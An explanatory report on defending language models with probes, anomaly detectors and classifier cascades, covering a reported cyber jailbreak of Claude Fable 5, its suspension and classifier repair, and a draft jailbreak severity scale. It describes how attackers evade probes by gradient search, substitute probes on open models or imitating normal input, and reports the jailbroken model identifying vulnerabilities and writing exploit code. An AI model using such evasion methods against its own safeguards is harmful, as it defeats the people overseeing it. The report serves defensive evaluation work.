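
A probe can use the guarded model's interpretation of a disguised request, but the miss rates on newly disguised attacks show that this advantage isn't reliable. The model may represent the request's meaning in a way that the probe's training examples didn't cover.

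An attacker who has copies of both the guarded model and the probe can calculate how each small change to a prompt would affect the probe's score, then search for a prompt that keeps the score low while the model still answers. In principle, this search can defeat a detector that performs very well on ordinary attacks. Anthropic's bounty testers had only API access, and Google's tests used attacks written by a language model, so neither set of results measures resistance to this kind of search.

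Keeping a probe's weights secret is particularly important in a cascade, because an attacker who defeats the probe never faces the second layer. Running a small text classifier on all traffic as well would force the attacker to get past both. Operators of open models have a harder problem, because anyone can download the model and train a substitute probe on its activations. A prompt that gets past the substitute may also get past the operator's probe.

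An attacker can imitate normal input without having a copy of the anomaly detector, because ordinary language is easy to write. In Ganguly and colleagues' tests, some harmful prompts looked more normal than harmless ones, even though nobody had written them to fool the detector. Imitation is harder in a narrow service, such as an assistant for bank customers, where someone seeking help with malware can't easily make the whole conversation look like normal use.

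Combining a text classifier with an anomaly detector can help, because the attacker then has to find a prompt that gets past both and still produces a useful answer. The tests described here can't establish which kind of layer is most robust, because they used different attackers, budgets and definitions of success.

### Repairing Claude Fable 5

Attackers eventually find weaknesses, so an operator also has to be able to repair a layer quickly. Anthropic had to do this when the US export controls of June 2026 led it to suspend Fable 5 three days after launch. The technique in the Amazon researchers' report had got the model to identify several vulnerabilities and write code demonstrating how to exploit one of them.

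Anthropic repeated the work with other models to find out how much the technique helped an attacker. Less capable models, including GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could also produce the exploit demonstration. Anthropic concluded that the technique had exposed no ability unique to its most capable models.

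The company classified this as a minor jailbreak, meaning one that works only on requests in the safety margin or ambiguous requests close to it. A narrow harmful jailbreak produces one specific kind of behaviour the classifiers are meant to prevent, and a universal jailbreak produces a whole class of such behaviour. Anthropic said that, as of 30 June, nobody had found a universal jailbreak for Fable 5.

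Anthropic nevertheless trained a new classifier to block the technique, though the new classifier raised more false alarms, and Fable 5 returned 19 days after the suspension. Anthropic could make the fix in that time partly because the classifier is separate from the model and could be replaced without retraining Fable 5.

The new classifier's block rate of over 99% measures protection against one reported technique, not variations of it, which is a common weakness of tests on known attacks. Researchers at the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the safeguards before and after the repair. Anthropic says the researchers consider both versions extraordinarily strong, but gives no figures from their tests.

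A builder who repairs a layer should give new testers the same time and access that the original attackers had, and let them try to adapt the reported technique. The builder should also rerun older attacks, since retraining can weaken protection that used to work, and check the false-alarm rate on harmless requests similar to the blocked ones. Anthropic now invites researchers to report possible cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 through HackerOne, a service for reporting security flaws, which should help it find some variations of known attacks before criminals use them.

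### Scoring the severity of a jailbreak

The suspension also showed that companies and governments had no agreed way to judge how serious a jailbreak is. In early July, Anthropic published a draft scale called Cyber Jailbreak Severity, or CJS, which it is developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The scale scores a jailbreak technique on four criteria.

| Criterion | Lower score | Higher score |
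|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Existing tools can already do the same | The output significantly speeds up the work of experts |
| Breadth | The technique works on one vulnerability | It works on many targets and tasks |
| Ease of weaponisation | Turning it into an attack takes skilled prompting and many attempts | It works almost immediately |
| Discoverability | Finding it takes months of specialist work | It is already public |

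The scores add up to a level from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), with each level several times as serious as the one below. If there is no capability gain, scoring stops and the result is CJS-0. Reviewers can raise the calculated level but not lower it. They might raise it if nobody can fix the weakness soon, or if a narrow technique has revealed a critical flaw in widely used software. This is useful because a sum can understate the danger of a technique that scores very high on one criterion and low on the others.

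If Anthropic's comparison with other models is right, the technique in the Amazon report gave attackers no capability gain and would score CJS-0. An agreed scale might have helped the government and the company discuss the report before the model became unavailable to everyone. But Anthropic drafted the scale after the suspension and has an interest in low scores for jailbreaks of its own models. The scale would be more credible if outside reviewers assigned the scores, especially for capability gain, because that score depends on what other tools the reviewer tests.

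A jailbreak's severity depends partly on what other tools can do, so it can change over time. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. If a jailbreak had gotten a model to find the flaw when no other tool could, it would have been severe. The same jailbreak would score CJS-0 today, because every security scanner detects the flaw. Anyone who records a severity score should therefore record the date and the tools used for comparison.
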